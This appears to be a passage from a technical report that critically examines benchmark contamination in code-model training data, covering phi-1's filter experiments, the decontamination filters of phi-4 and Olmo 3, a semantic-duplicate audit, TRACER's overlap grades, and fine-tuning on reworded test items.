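The second line gives the same tree as the first, because the parser drops the comment and only the names differ. The third line has `Add` in place of `Mult`, so its tree is one edit away. The tree also omits parentheses, as *PrivCode* (2025) points out. Python's parser keeps docstrings as strings in the tree, so a filter has to remove them separately. The distance that Gunasekar and colleagues used ignored names, comments and docstrings.

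Other methods compare subtrees instead of whole trees. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) describes a procedure that deletes the leaves of both trees, which hold the variable and function names, then computes the share of one program's subtrees that also occur in the other. This could find a benchmark solution inside a long file, even though the edit distance between the whole trees would be large. The difference hardly matters for phi-1, because its exercises average only about 200 tokens.

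Comparing syntax trees can also give a misleading measure of how similar two programs are. Suppose a function's tree has 60 labels, and the match rate is the share of labels that need no edit. Replacing `<` with `>` can make the function return the largest value instead of the smallest, yet the match rate is still 98%. Conversely, a loop that appends to a list and a one-line list comprehension can do the same job but have quite different trees.

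Gunasekar and colleagues removed exercises using match-rate thresholds of 0.95, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. The two closest-pair programs match at 1.0. An exercise that matches at 0.96 finds the closest pair of numbers and returns their average, so it contains a full solution to the HumanEval problem plus one extra step. At 0.9, the HumanEval problem asks for all prefixes of a string, while the exercise increases each number in a list by the count of numbers after it. Both loop over positions and append to a list, but they share little else. At 0.83, one program rescales numbers to run from 0 to 1 and the other counts values in ten ranges. Most people would call the exercises at 1.0 and 0.96 contamination and those at 0.9 and 0.83 ordinary practice.

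### The scores after retraining

The loosest filter, at a match rate of 0.95, removed 42,500 exercises (5% of the set), and the strictest, at 0.8, removed 354,000 (40%). For each match rate, the researchers also split HumanEval into problems with at least one close match in the original exercises ("similar") and problems with none. The StarCoder scores are for a version with an added prompt that improves its results.

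| Match rate | HumanEval problems | StarCoder | phi-1, all exercises | phi-1, retrained | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 71 similar | 57.7% | 81.7% | 74.6% | −7.1 |
| 0.95 | 93 non-similar | 29.0% | 26.9% | 32.3% | +5.4 |
| 0.95 | all 164 | 41.5% | 50.6% | 50.6% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 93 similar | 48.4% | 63.4% | 51.6% | −11.8 |
| 0.9 | 71 non-similar | 32.4% | 33.8% | 36.6% | +2.8 |
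| 0.9 | all 164 | 41.5% | 50.6% | 45.1% | −5.5 |
| 0.85 | 106 similar | 47.2% | 62.3% | 52.8% | −9.5 |
| 0.85 | 58 non-similar | 31.0% | 29.3% | 34.5% | +5.2 |
| 0.85 | all 164 | 41.5% | 50.6% | 46.3% | −4.3 |
| 0.8 | 116 similar | 45.7% | 59.5% | 52.6% | −6.9 |
| 0.8 | 48 non-similar | 31.2% | 29.2% | 27.1% | −2.1 |
| 0.8 | all 164 | 41.5% | 50.6% | 45.1% | −5.5 |

Fine-tuning on the full set had added about 22 points to the base model's 29%. With the strictest filter, about 16 of those points remained. Gunasekar and colleagues took this as proof that contamination, even in a loose sense, did not explain the gain.

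The unchanged total in the 0.95 row hides two opposite changes. After retraining, phi-1 solved 53 of the 71 similar problems instead of 58, a fall of 7.1 points, and 30 of the other problems instead of 25, a rise of 5.4 points. The fall would make sense if the removed exercises had leaked something about the similar problems. The rise is harder to explain, since removing exercises that resemble other problems should not help much. It is probably mostly noise, so the fall, which is also five problems, could be noise too.

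With 164 problems and a score near 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 164), or about 3.9 points. For the subsets in the 0.95 row, it is closer to five. Comparing two models on the same problems can be more precise, depending on how many individual results changed. At a match rate of 0.8, phi-1 solved nine fewer problems than before. That drop is three standard errors and almost certainly real if phi-1 lost nine problems and gained none, but only 1.3 standard errors if it lost 29 and gained 20. The researchers did not publish results for individual problems, so the standard error of the drop can't be calculated.

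The three rows below 0.95 are not independent confirmation either, because all four comparisons use the same original phi-1. If that model happened to do unusually well on the similar problems, every row would show a fall. Checkpoint selection adds some uncertainty too. Gunasekar and colleagues saved the fine-tuned model every 1,000 steps and kept the best version, but did not state what they judged it on. If they used HumanEval, the scores are slightly too high, and no overlap filter can correct that. Matton and colleagues list this kind of selection as a separate source of inflated scores.

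### Where the lead over StarCoder came from

Gunasekar and colleagues write that the retrained phi-1 still beat StarCoder by a large margin. The original model led by 15 problems. The retrained model also led by 15 after the loosest filter, but by only 6, 8 and 6 after the stricter ones. A lead of six problems is 3.7 percentage points, about the size of the standard error.

Subtracting neighbouring rows of the table shows where the original lead came from. Any problem with a match at 0.95 also has one at 0.9, so the difference between those two rows gives the problems whose closest match fell between 0.9 and 0.95.

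| Closest match among the exercises | Problems | phi-1 solved | StarCoder solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 71 | 58 | 41 |
| 0.9 to 0.95 | 22 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.85 to 0.9 | 13 | 7 | 5 |
| 0.8 to 0.85 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| below 0.8 | 48 | 14 | 15 |

phi-1's entire lead came from the 71 problems with a very close match in its fine-tuning data. On the other 93 problems it solved 25 and StarCoder solved 27. The middle groups are small, but they show no sign that a match between 0.8 and 0.95 helped.

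Some of the 17 extra problems may not have been leaks, because the 71 similar problems are partly easier. StarCoder never trained on CodeExercises, yet it scored 57.7% on those problems and 29.0% on the rest. Common tasks with short, standard solutions are likely both to appear among 879,500 exercises and to be easy for any model.

StarCoder is an imperfect measure of difficulty, though, because its own training data contained HumanEval material. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang et al.) found that 8% to 18% of the benchmark overlapped with large pre-training sets, including StarCoder's. *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (2024) found that models do much better on problems whose solutions resemble their training data, regardless of the problems' difficulty and length. Some of StarCoder's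 advantage on the 71 problems may therefore come from leakage. If so, the problems are harder than its score suggests, and the comparison understates how much phi-1 gained from near-copies.

After retraining without matches of 0.95 or more, phi-1 still solved 53 of the 71 problems. If only those matches had helped, it should have lost most of its lead. This filter, the loosest, possibly left many less similar variants of the same programs in the data. It removed about 600 exercises for each matched problem, while the strictest filter removed about 3,000. With so many similar exercises, removing the closest ones may not matter until the next closest are removed too. That would fit the totals, which fell between 0.95 and 0.9 and then stayed level. It would also mean that a filter at 0.95 was too loose for this data, even though the examples suggest that a filter at 0.9 already makes many false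 removals.

### The control that is missing

The stricter filters removed up to 40% of the fine-tuning data, and a model may do worse with less data whatever it contained. To separate this from the effect of leakage, the researchers would have needed a further run for each filter, in which they removed the same number of exercises at random. The drop in the score then splits into two parts:

S(full) − S(filtered) = [S(full) − S(random)] + [S(random) − S(filtered)]

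The first bracket is the drop in score from having fewer exercises, and the second is the effect of losing these particular exercises. At a match rate of 0.8, the total drop was 5.5 points. If randomly removing 354,000 exercises had lowered the score to 46%, 4.6 of those points would be due to the smaller data set. If it had left the score at 50%, nearly the whole drop would be due to which exercises were removed. Each control run would have taken little compute, since fine-tuning phi-1 took seven hours on eight GPUs, although a fair estimate would need several random draws.

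The non-similar problems offer a partial substitute. If having less data had hurt phi-1 in general, its score on these problems should have fallen too, but it rose in three of the four runs. Given the small numbers, this is only weak evidence that the loss was specific to the similar problems.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues ran the full control on CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), they removed 50, 100 or 150 million images from a set of about 200 million, choosing the images most similar to a test set, the least similar, or a random selection. They then trained CLIP from scratch on the rest. Accuracy fell much faster when they removed the most similar images than when they removed the same number at random, so the smaller training set doesn't fully explain the loss.

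Even this control does not separate leakage from useful practice. Mayilvahanan and colleagues note that when so many images were removed, they were no longer specific to one test set, and accuracy also fell on related tests. They therefore removed only images that were closer to a benchmark of sketches than any image in a standard reference set was. This narrower cut, 4% of the images, lowered CLIP's accuracy on the sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%, so most of its accuracy did not depend on the near matches.

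Researchers who study data attribution, which traces a model's output back to the training documents behind it, also remove equal numbers of documents when they compare methods. In one such comparison, *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), removing every document annotated as evidence for a set of 50 facts lowered accuracy on those facts by only 9 points. With several gradient-based methods, removing the selected documents lowered it by more than 15 points. Those removals also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same kind by 8 to 15 points, because the selections included documents from which the model learned the general pattern of the answers.

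phi-1's strictest filter probably did something similar, since an exercise with a loop that appends to a list teaches a pattern that many HumanEval solutions need. A control benchmark would have helped to separate the two effects. The original phi-1 scored 55.5% on MBPP, another set of short Python tasks, and if the retrained models had also done worse there, general practice would be the likelier explanation. Gunasekar and colleagues report no MBPP scores for the retrained models.

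### Fifty new problems

A separate test in the same paper does not require deciding which programs to remove. A team with no access to CodeExercises or the final model wrote 50 new problems in the HumanEval format and tried to make them unlike anything in real code or coding exercises. One problem is to write a function that sorts two lists, joins them, squares the entries at even positions, drops those below a threshold and removes duplicates. GPT-4 graded each solution from 0 to 10, so a nearly correct program received partial credit. In the table, phi-1-base is the model before fine-tuning, and phi-1-small is a 350-million-parameter version that went through the same training as phi-1, including fine-tuning on CodeExercises.

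| Model | HumanEval | New problems | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-Mono 350M | 13% | 19% | +6 |
| CodeGen-Mono 16.1B | 29% | 38% | +9 |
| Replit | 22% | 37% | +15 |
| StarCoder | 34% | 51% | +17 |
| phi-1-base | 29% | 37% | +8 |
| phi-1-small | 45% | 45% | 0 |
| phi-1 | 51% | 52% | +1 |

On the new problems, phi-1 led StarCoder by one point, compared with 17 on HumanEval, and phi-1-small dropped from second place to third. These figures do not support Gunasekar and colleagues' statements that the new problems gave the same ranking as HumanEval and that phi-1 again scored significantly higher than StarCoder.

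The last column is more worrying. Every model that had not trained on the exercises scored higher on the new problems than on HumanEval, as expected with partial credit, while the two that had trained on them scored almost the same on both. Inflated HumanEval scores would produce this pattern. It could also arise if phi-1's wrong answers tended to be completely wrong, because partial credit would then add little. With 50 problems, the standard error could be as high as seven points.

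The same figures are good evidence that much of the improvement was real. Fine-tuning raised the score on the new problems, which could not have leaked, from 37% to 52%. That 15-point gain is roughly 70% of the 22-point gain on HumanEval, close to the three quarters that survived the strictest filter. Both estimates are rough, so the agreement may be partly luck. Gunasekar and colleagues also show examples in which fine-tuning made the model better at using Pygame and Tkinter, two graphics libraries that do not appear in the exercises. The improvement had limits, though, as phi-1 scored low on CRUXEval.

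### Criticism and the filter for phi-4

Yang and colleagues cite phi-1's synthetic training data as an example of data that resembles HumanEval in ways n-gram overlap cannot detect. They found reworded versions of 12.8% of the HumanEval problems in CodeAlpaca, which was generated by GPT-3.5. Phi-1's exercises may have contained as many, since GPT-3.5 generated them too and their format was closer to HumanEval's, but the CodeAlpaca result does not prove it.

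A result from Matton and colleagues is almost a control for this kind of training. They added evol-instruct, a popular synthetic set of coding tasks, to the fine-tuning data of one of Cohere's models. The model's score rose by 9% on HumanEval and 2% on MBPP, but did not change on 161 new problems that annotators with competitive programming experience had written for them. The new problems are harder, which may explain part of the difference. Matton and colleagues leave open whether evol-instruct contains leaked test items or simply covers most kinds of short interview-style problems. They think the distinction matters little once training data covers most of a domain, because a model can then score well whether or not it memorises.

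Many of the phi-1 researchers later worked on phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) write in *Phi-4 Technical Report* that they improved decontamination over earlier Phi models. Their filter covers 20 benchmarks, including HumanEval. It removes any training text that shares a run of 13 words with a test item, unless the run is on a list of stock phrases. It then counts shared 7-word runs and divides by the number of 7-word runs in the shorter text, so that a long document's length doesn't hide its overlap with a short test item.

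In their example, a training problem gives the weight of a new crew member in a boat, and the solver must find the number of oarsmen. The test problem swaps the known and unknown quantities, so the training problem contains its answer, and the 13-word rule catches the overlap. For code, however, the phi-4 filter relied on shared wording, which had failed to find the closest-pair duplicate in phi-1's exercises. Abdin and colleagues put more trust in new tests, and evaluated phi-4 on mathematics competitions held after they had collected all the training data.

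### What the base model already knew

The filters for phi-1 covered only the exercises, not the pre-training data. Much of that data came from The Stack, a collection of public GitHub code. Matton and colleagues found every HumanEval prompt in at least 43 places on GitHub, and they cite *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* for the finding that The Stack contains 18.9% of the benchmark. The classifier that selected code for its educational value may well have kept such examples.

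Gunasekar and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning helped phi-1 reorganise knowledge from pre-training. If so, fine-tuning could also have made any HumanEval solutions that leaked into the pre-training data easier to recall. Retraining on filtered exercises would not reveal this, because every retrained model started from the same pre-trained base.

This problem has become much larger. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a test in which a base model is given three solved HumanEval problems and a fourth to complete. MiMo-V2.5-Base completed the fourth and then wrote out the next problem in the benchmark. The paper reports HumanEval leak rates of 73.8% for this model and 96.3% for ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base. Anyone who repeated the phi-1 experiment on such a model would learn nothing from filtering the fine-tuning data against HumanEval, because the model could already recite the benchmark.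 They would need to test it on new problems.

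## Olmo 3: a published filter and the duplicates that passed it

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether phi-1's exercises leaked HumanEval. Olmo 3, a family of language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, is much easier to check because the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published its filter code and the training data for every stage. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched that data for semantic duplicates of test items. They found at least one for every MBPP problem they checked and for about 76% of a set of problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site.

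The Olmo team wrote a new filter, decon, for the midtraining data and for the long-document stage that followed, which drew on the same pools. According to *Olmo 3*, they concentrated on these stages because earlier studies suggested that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. They used the older filter from *Tulu 3* for the fine-tuning data.

### How decon finds a match

Decon compares training documents with an index of n-grams from every benchmark in the team's evaluation suite. The index covers the benchmarks' training and validation parts as well as their test parts, because the team evaluated some models on those too, to get larger samples. Each training document then goes through two phases:

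1. In the detection phase, decon takes n-grams from the document at regular, non-overlapping intervals and looks each one up in the index.
2. If one matches, the cluster expansion phase checks the neighbouring n-grams on both sides and counts how many of them match too. This gives a contamination score, and decon removes the document if the score is above a threshold.

Sampling saves a great deal of time, but it can miss short matches. A run of L shared words contains L − n + 1 shared n-grams. If decon looks up one n-gram in every s, it is certain to hit the run when L − n + 1 is at least s, and otherwise hits it with probability (L − n + 1)/s. Spiesberger and colleagues list decon as a 13-gram method. If s is also 13, the smallest interval at which the sampled n-grams don't overlap, a copied run of 25 words is certain to trigger a hit, a run of 19 words has a 54% chance, and a run of 13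 words has an 8% chance.

Ai2's documentation for decon gives default parameters and a single score threshold to adjust. Lowering the threshold makes the filter stricter, but only for documents that had a hit in the detection phase. A reworded problem that shares no full n-gram with the original never receives a score, so no threshold will remove it. For example, the rewritten function D from the first section would pass at any threshold because its longest run in common with the benchmark function is six tokens.

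The team set the threshold by reading many matches and weighing missed duplicates against false removals. They were looking for training texts derived directly from a test item, not texts that only share a source with it, such as a news article quoted in a reading-comprehension test. This target is narrower than the one Spiesberger and colleagues used.

Reading the matches also exposed faults unrelated to the threshold. The first version failed to remove SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension benchmark, because of a text-preparation error. It also mishandled DROP, where each item is a short question about a long passage. GPT-3's filter had also had trouble with DROP's passages. The team then changed decon to compare questions, answers and passages separately. Decon now relies mainly on the question, and uses a matching answer or passage as supporting evidence when the question is short or edited.

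The fine-tuning filter removes an example if it contains at least half of a test item's 8-grams. The Olmo team added two exceptions to reduce false removals. They ignored matches on generic phrases, which they chose by hand for each benchmark, and in mathematics data they ignored n-grams made up mostly of single characters, since these are usually symbols.

### What happened to scores when decon removed its matches

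Much of the contamination decon found was blatant. Older datasets such as Flan, which consists of benchmark items rewritten with templates, contained complete validation or test sets with fixed text between the fields. To measure the effect of this contamination, the Olmo team did two midtraining runs of 100 billion tokens each, one with the filtered data and one with the unfiltered data.

Removing the matches substantially lowered the scores on DROP, SQuAD and the mathematics benchmark Minerva. On LeetCode programming problems, the model scored close to zero with or without the matches. GSM8K had leaked completely, yet the model did better on it after the filter removed the copies. The team behind Marin, another open model, had seen the same effect and attributed it to the leaked copies being formatted differently from the test. That fits the CRUXEval result on reversed assertions.

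The Olmo team points out that the lower DROP score is ambiguous. Decon removed more than 60,000 of the benchmark's own training examples along with the test material, so the score could have fallen because the model lost legitimate training data, because it lost leaked answers, or both. As with phi-1, there was no control run to separate the two effects.

### Searching by meaning

Spiesberger and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter embedding model to turn the training texts into vectors. They included all the post-training data of Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers without long reasoning: 2 million prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers for preference tuning, and 169,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. They added a random 1% of the pre-training and midtraining data, for a total of about 260 GB of text.

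For each test problem and each of the five datasets, the researchers kept the 0.1% of texts with the highest cosine similarity to the problem and chose 100 of them, either the closest or a random sample. Gemini 3 Flash then judged each pair of problem and text. A pair counted as a semantic duplicate if the training text posed the same task, posed a harder task that included it, or supplied the insight needed to solve it. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, checked the pairs that Flash flagged.

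One MBPP problem asks for a Python function that returns the volume of a sphere. Its duplicate is a C-style function in the pre-training data, which computes `(4/3) * M_PI * pow(x, 3)`. The two share almost no text. (The duplicate is also wrong, because `4/3` equals 1 in C's integer arithmetic.)

All 257 MBPP test problems had a duplicate among the closest 100 matches per dataset, and 99.6% had one in the random samples. For CodeForces, a set of 468 contest problems, the figure was 75.9%, and easier problems were more likely to have a duplicate. Checking only the closest match would have found duplicates for 90% of the MBPP problems but 28.4% of the CodeForces problems. The researchers found no duplicates for MuSR, a benchmark of long murder mysteries, where even the closest texts had a similarity of only about 0.4.

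Candidates with a similarity below 0.35 were almost never duplicates, while 60% to 85% of those above 0.8 were. In Xin's audit of mathematics data, most of the pairs flagged at a cutoff of 0.80 were not contaminated. The embedding models, subjects and definitions all differ, so a cosine threshold that works in one project is weak evidence for the right threshold in another.

### How far to trust the judge

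Spiesberger and colleagues tested the first judge on 190 pairs that they labelled by hand. It accepted at least 96% of the pairs that they considered the same task. It did worse when the training problem was harder and included the test problem, missing 30.4% of these pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. They describe their prevalence figures as lower bounds because the judge missed more duplicates than it wrongly accepted, and because they did not search most of the pre-training data.

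For CodeForces, that conclusion is less secure than it looks. A problem counts as duplicated if any of its candidates is a duplicate, and with 100 candidates from each of five datasets, the judge has 500 chances to flag one wrongly. At a false-positive rate of 0.3%, about 78% of problems (1 − 0.997⁵⁰⁰) would be wrongly flagged at least once. The hand-labelled sample had 23 CodeForces pairs in each category, far too few to rule out such a rate. Gemini 3 Pro presumably caught many of the mistakes, but the hand-labelled pairs tested only the first judge.

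The MBPP result does not have this weakness. About 40% of the candidates there were duplicates, so a few false positives make no difference.

### What other filters would have removed

Spiesberger and colleagues then ran published filters and some standard methods for finding near-copies on the duplicate pairs they had confirmed. The table shows the share of pairs each one removed.

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
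|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: shared run of 50 characters | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3: shared 13-gram | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3: decon | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5: full pipeline | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| Near-copy detection plus 13-gram containment | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| Code-clone detection | not run | 0.21% |
| Embeddings made for code, similarity of at least 0.8 | not run | 0.20% |
| All of them together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

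The midtraining and fine-tuning data had already been filtered before the audit, which removed the easy matches, so these figures don't measure the share of all duplicates that a filter would catch in raw data. A filter that catches 95% of the duplicates in a dataset will find nothing when it is run again on what is left. The table shows that methods based on shared wording miss most of the remaining duplicates, and that combining several such methods hardly helps.

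MBPP's very low figures are also easy to explain, because its prompts can be shorter than 13 words. "Write a function to find the volume of a sphere" has ten, so a 13-gram filter can match only on the solution code.

*Olmo 3* lists MBPP in its evaluation suites but not CodeForces, so the team probably never filtered for CodeForces problems. This could be why 15.3% of the CodeForces duplicates were nearly word for word, compared with 2.2% for MBPP. Even so, all the filters together removed only 10.87% of the CodeForces pairs, so they missed some of the near-verbatim ones too.

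Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed nine model reports from 2020 to 2025 and found that every filter described in any detail relied on shared wording. The n-grams ranged from 10 words for DeepSeek-R1 to 20 for Claude Opus 4.5. Only the Gemini 2.5 report mentioned a semantic filter, and it didn't name the method.

### Exact copies of ZebraLogic

The audit also found exact copies of puzzles from ZebraLogic, a benchmark that Ai2 uses, in the reinforcement-learning data of Olmo 3 Instruct. ZebraLogic has 1,000 logic puzzles in which the solver works out from a list of clues which person has which house, drink or pet. The data contained at least 49.5% of these puzzles with their solutions, and at least 70% of those with a grid of 4 by 4 or larger. Spiesberger and colleagues report that the Olmo team has since fixed the error.

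A stricter threshold would not have caught the duplicates, because an exact copy contains all of a test item's 8-grams and the fine-tuning filter already flags a match at half. More likely causes are a benchmark missing from the filter's list, a text-preparation error like the one that affected SQuAD v2, or an overly broad exception for generic phrases. A developer can catch such faults by planting a few test items in the data and checking that the filter removes them.

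The copies may have raised the reported score. Olmo 3 Instruct solved 18% of ZebraLogic after supervised fine-tuning, 28.4% after preference tuning and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. The researchers found no copies in the preference data, so they attribute the first increase to better general reasoning. They think the copies probably caused the second increase, of 4.5 points. Without a training run that leaves the copies out, that explanation is a guess, because reinforcement learning also trained the model on mathematics and code. The model did not simply memorise the answers, since it had trained on half of the benchmark but solved only about a third.

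### Should a shared algorithm count?

Spiesberger and colleagues had a language model sort 1,150 CodeForces duplicates and 1,200 MBPP duplicates by form.

| Form of duplication | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Different programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Different natural language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Complementary problem (keep the even numbers, remove the odd ones) | 1.6% | 4.1% |
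| More general problem that includes the test problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Same algorithm, different problem statement | 63.2% | 42.9% |

Pairs that only share an algorithm are the largest group for both benchmarks and a clear majority for CodeForces. Excluding them would probably lower the 76% figure for CodeForces a good deal, because only about 420 pairs would remain for 468 problems. It would affect MBPP less, since most of its problems have dozens of duplicates.

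One MBPP problem is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any substring of a binary string. The matching training example is to find the largest sum of any consecutive run in a list of integers. Its standard solution is Kadane's algorithm, which keeps a running total as it goes through the list once and restarts when the total becomes negative. The same algorithm solves the MBPP problem if each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1.

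The argument for counting this pair as contamination is that the algorithm is the hard part. A programmer who has never seen it would need time to find it, while one who has seen it only has to replace the digits. Readers usually take a benchmark score as evidence of how a model handles unfamiliar problems, and this problem was not really unfamiliar.

On the other hand, Kadane's algorithm is in many textbooks, and a programming test should give a model credit for having learned it. Keeping MBPP private would not have kept the algorithm out of the training data, so the pair is not direct contamination as Angulo and colleagues define it. Recognising a known algorithm behind an unfamiliar story is also a large part of the skill that contest problems test.

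Removing such pairs would also mean losing a lot of training data. From the 40% of close candidates that were duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem. For 257 problems, that is 10% of the training data, or somewhat less because one example can duplicate several problems. If the filter ignored pairs that share only an algorithm, the figure would be about 6%. Either would be a large loss for one benchmark of beginners' exercises, and the benefit is uncertain because the audit's fine-tuning experiments used reworded and altered test items, so they do not measure how much a shared algorithm by itself raises a score.

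Spiesberger and colleagues discuss the broader objection that developers may want to cover every common task in training, and that a model trained this way can be useful even if it generalises poorly. They accept this but want developers to say so openly, because the score then no longer measures performance on problems unlike those in training. Their point holds whether or not developers remove the data. A developer can reasonably keep examples that teach Kadane's algorithm without presenting the MBPP score as evidence about new kinds of problems.

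### Four grades of overlap

In *TRACER*, Di, Huang and Zhang (2026) replace the yes-or-no question with four grades. They drew pairs from three benchmarks (HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench) and three fine-tuning sets for code. Two of the three researchers labelled each pair by hand. The last column gives the number of pairs with each grade in their 540-pair test set.

| Grade | Benchmark task | Training task | Pairs |
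|---|---|---|---|
| Functionally identical | Return the largest number in a list | Find the largest number in an array | 29 |
| Nearly identical | Return the largest number in a list | Return the largest number and its position | 108 |
| Shared logic | Return the longest string, with a rule for ties | Print the longest string | 128 |
| Unrelated | Reverse a string | Find the shortest path in a graph | 275 |

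The detection method, also called TRACER, has four steps. A language model first rewrites every task description in a uniform style. An embedding model then compares the descriptions, and TRACER labels pairs with a similarity of 0.9 or more as identical and pairs at 0.6 or below as unrelated. A language model grades the pairs in between. Finally, TRACER discards pairs in which either task is trivial, such as taking the length of a list, because such tasks appear throughout programming material.

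With GPT-5 as the language model, TRACER reached an F1 score of 0.91 on the four grades. (F1 combines precision, the share of flagged pairs that are right, with recall, the share of true pairs found, and its maximum is 1.) Di and colleagues also merged the first three grades into "contaminated" to compare TRACER with older detectors:

| Detector | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACER | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
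| Text and program similarity | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Word-based search (ROOTS) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| LLM Decontaminator | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

Part of this gap comes from the definition of contamination, which includes 128 pairs, out of 265, that share only their logic. A detector that found every identical and nearly identical pair, and nothing else, would have a recall of 0.52 and an F1 of 0.68. The LLM Decontaminator, which Yang and colleagues built to find rephrased test items, flagged no uncontaminated pairs, but its recall was only 0.17, so it also missed many of the closer duplicates.

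The grades are also less distinct than the scores suggest. Many people would call the two longest-string tasks nearly identical, and 37% of GPT-5's errors came from confusing neighbouring grades. The prompt that screens out trivial tasks gives taking the maximum of an array as an example, so TRACER would discard the pair that Di and colleagues use to illustrate the highest grade. The screen removed 18.6% of the pairs that TRACER had flagged. MBPP has many trivial tasks, so applying the screen there would probably lower the audit's count of duplicates considerably.

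Similarity scores could not replace the language model. When Di and colleagues used embedding thresholds alone, F1 fell to 0.37 on the four grades and 0.58 on the yes-or-no question. Embeddings were useful mainly for cutting the number of pairs GPT-5 had to judge from 171,654 to 13,489, which lowered the cost from about $1,636 to $129 with no loss of accuracy.

A small model trained for the job would be even cheaper to run. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned an open model with 20 billion parameters on their judge's verdicts for CodeForces. On 512 new pairs, it found 107 of the 128 duplicates and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 384. A quarter of these pairs were duplicates, whereas the audit confirmed only about 0.5% of up to 234,000 CodeForces candidates as duplicates. At that rate, roughly two of every three removals would be false. The false removals would total only about 1,800 examples,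 less than 0.1% of the fine-tuning data even if all of them came from that data.

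## Fine-tuning on reworded and equivalent test items

Published filters missed most of the semantic duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues found in Olmo 3's training data. How much this matters depends on how far a missed duplicate raises a score, which researchers can measure only by deliberately training models on duplicates. In 2023, Yang and colleagues trained models on reworded versions of entire benchmarks. In 2026, Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on duplicates of only half of each benchmark, so they could also test whether scores on the other half improved.

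### Rewording a test until the filter misses it

In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang and colleagues had a strong language model such as GPT-4 reword each test question, then ran a detector, for example an n-gram filter, on the new version. If the detector still found a match, they asked for another version, and they dropped the question after a set number of failed attempts. One GSM8K problem begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day", and its reworded version begins "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day". The numbers and arithmetic stay the same, but a 10-gram filter finds no match.

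MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, where names, formulas and large numbers can reveal a copy. The researchers therefore changed number formats and capital letters, and switched between abbreviations and full terms. They made one version with only the questions reworded and another with the answer options reworded too. They also translated the questions into Chinese. For HumanEval, they rewrote the solutions with different names, styles and methods, and ported them to C, JavaScript, Rust, Go and Java.

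They fine-tuned small Llama models on these altered test sets, training for 16 epochs (full passes over the data) on MMLU, and then tested them on the original questions. The table shows results for the 13-billion-parameter models, Code Llama for HumanEval and Llama 2 for the other two benchmarks. The MMLU figures are for the versions that also changed the answer options.

| Benchmark | Before | Trained on the test itself | Trained on reworded items | Trained on translated items |
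|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 54.8% | 100% | 85.9% | 80.9% (Chinese) |
| GSM8K | 28.7% | 100% | 95.3% | not tested |
| HumanEval | 36.0% | 100% | 81.1% | 48.2% (C), 67.1% (five languages) |

GPT-4 scored 67.0% on HumanEval at the time, so a much smaller model had overtaken it by training on rewritten answers.

These gains are probably close to the most that rewording can produce, because the models trained on a version of nearly every test question and on no other data. The baselines are also not quite comparable, because on MMLU and GSM8K the original models had five worked examples in the prompt and the fine-tuned models had none. Yang and colleagues did not train a comparison model on similar questions from outside the test or hold back any test questions, so the total gain, as with CRUXEval, mixes recalled answers with practice at the task.

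Training on HumanEval solutions raised the 13B model's score even when the solutions were translated into another programming language. Rewritten Python solutions raised it by 45 points, while the same solutions in C raised it by 12. Using five languages together raised it by 31 points. The researchers attribute this larger gain to the model learning that the translated and original programs do the same job, but the combined set also had more examples, which may account for part of it.

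### Search first, then judge

In response, Yang and colleagues built the LLM Decontaminator, a filter that works in two steps. For each test item, an embedding search finds the k most similar training examples. GPT-4 or another strong model then compares the test item with each of these and outputs true or false. The number of comparisons is the number of test items times k, however large the training set is, so MMLU's 14,042 test items require 14,042 comparisons when k = 1.

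The researchers used k = 1 when they scanned public datasets such as CodeAlpaca. That is enough for a rough estimate of how much of a benchmark has leaked, but not for cleaning the data, because the filter can then remove at most one example per test item. Most MBPP problems had dozens of duplicates in Olmo 3's data. To remove 30 duplicates of a problem, k must be at least 30, and higher if the search ranks unrelated examples among them.

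To compare their filter with older ones, they built sets of 200 pairs. Half of the pairs contained a test item and its altered version, and the other half were random. The table gives F1 scores. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a filter that finds no duplicates scores 0. The MMLU ranges cover abstract algebra, sociology and US history.

| Filter | MMLU, reworded | MMLU, in Chinese | HumanEval, reworded | HumanEval, in C |
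|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared 10-gram | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| General text embeddings | 0.805–0.985 | 0–0.179 | 0.938 | 0.774 |
| Multilingual embeddings | 0.111–0.985 | 0.939–1 | not tested | not tested |
| Code Llama embeddings | not tested | not tested | 0.903 | 0.438 |
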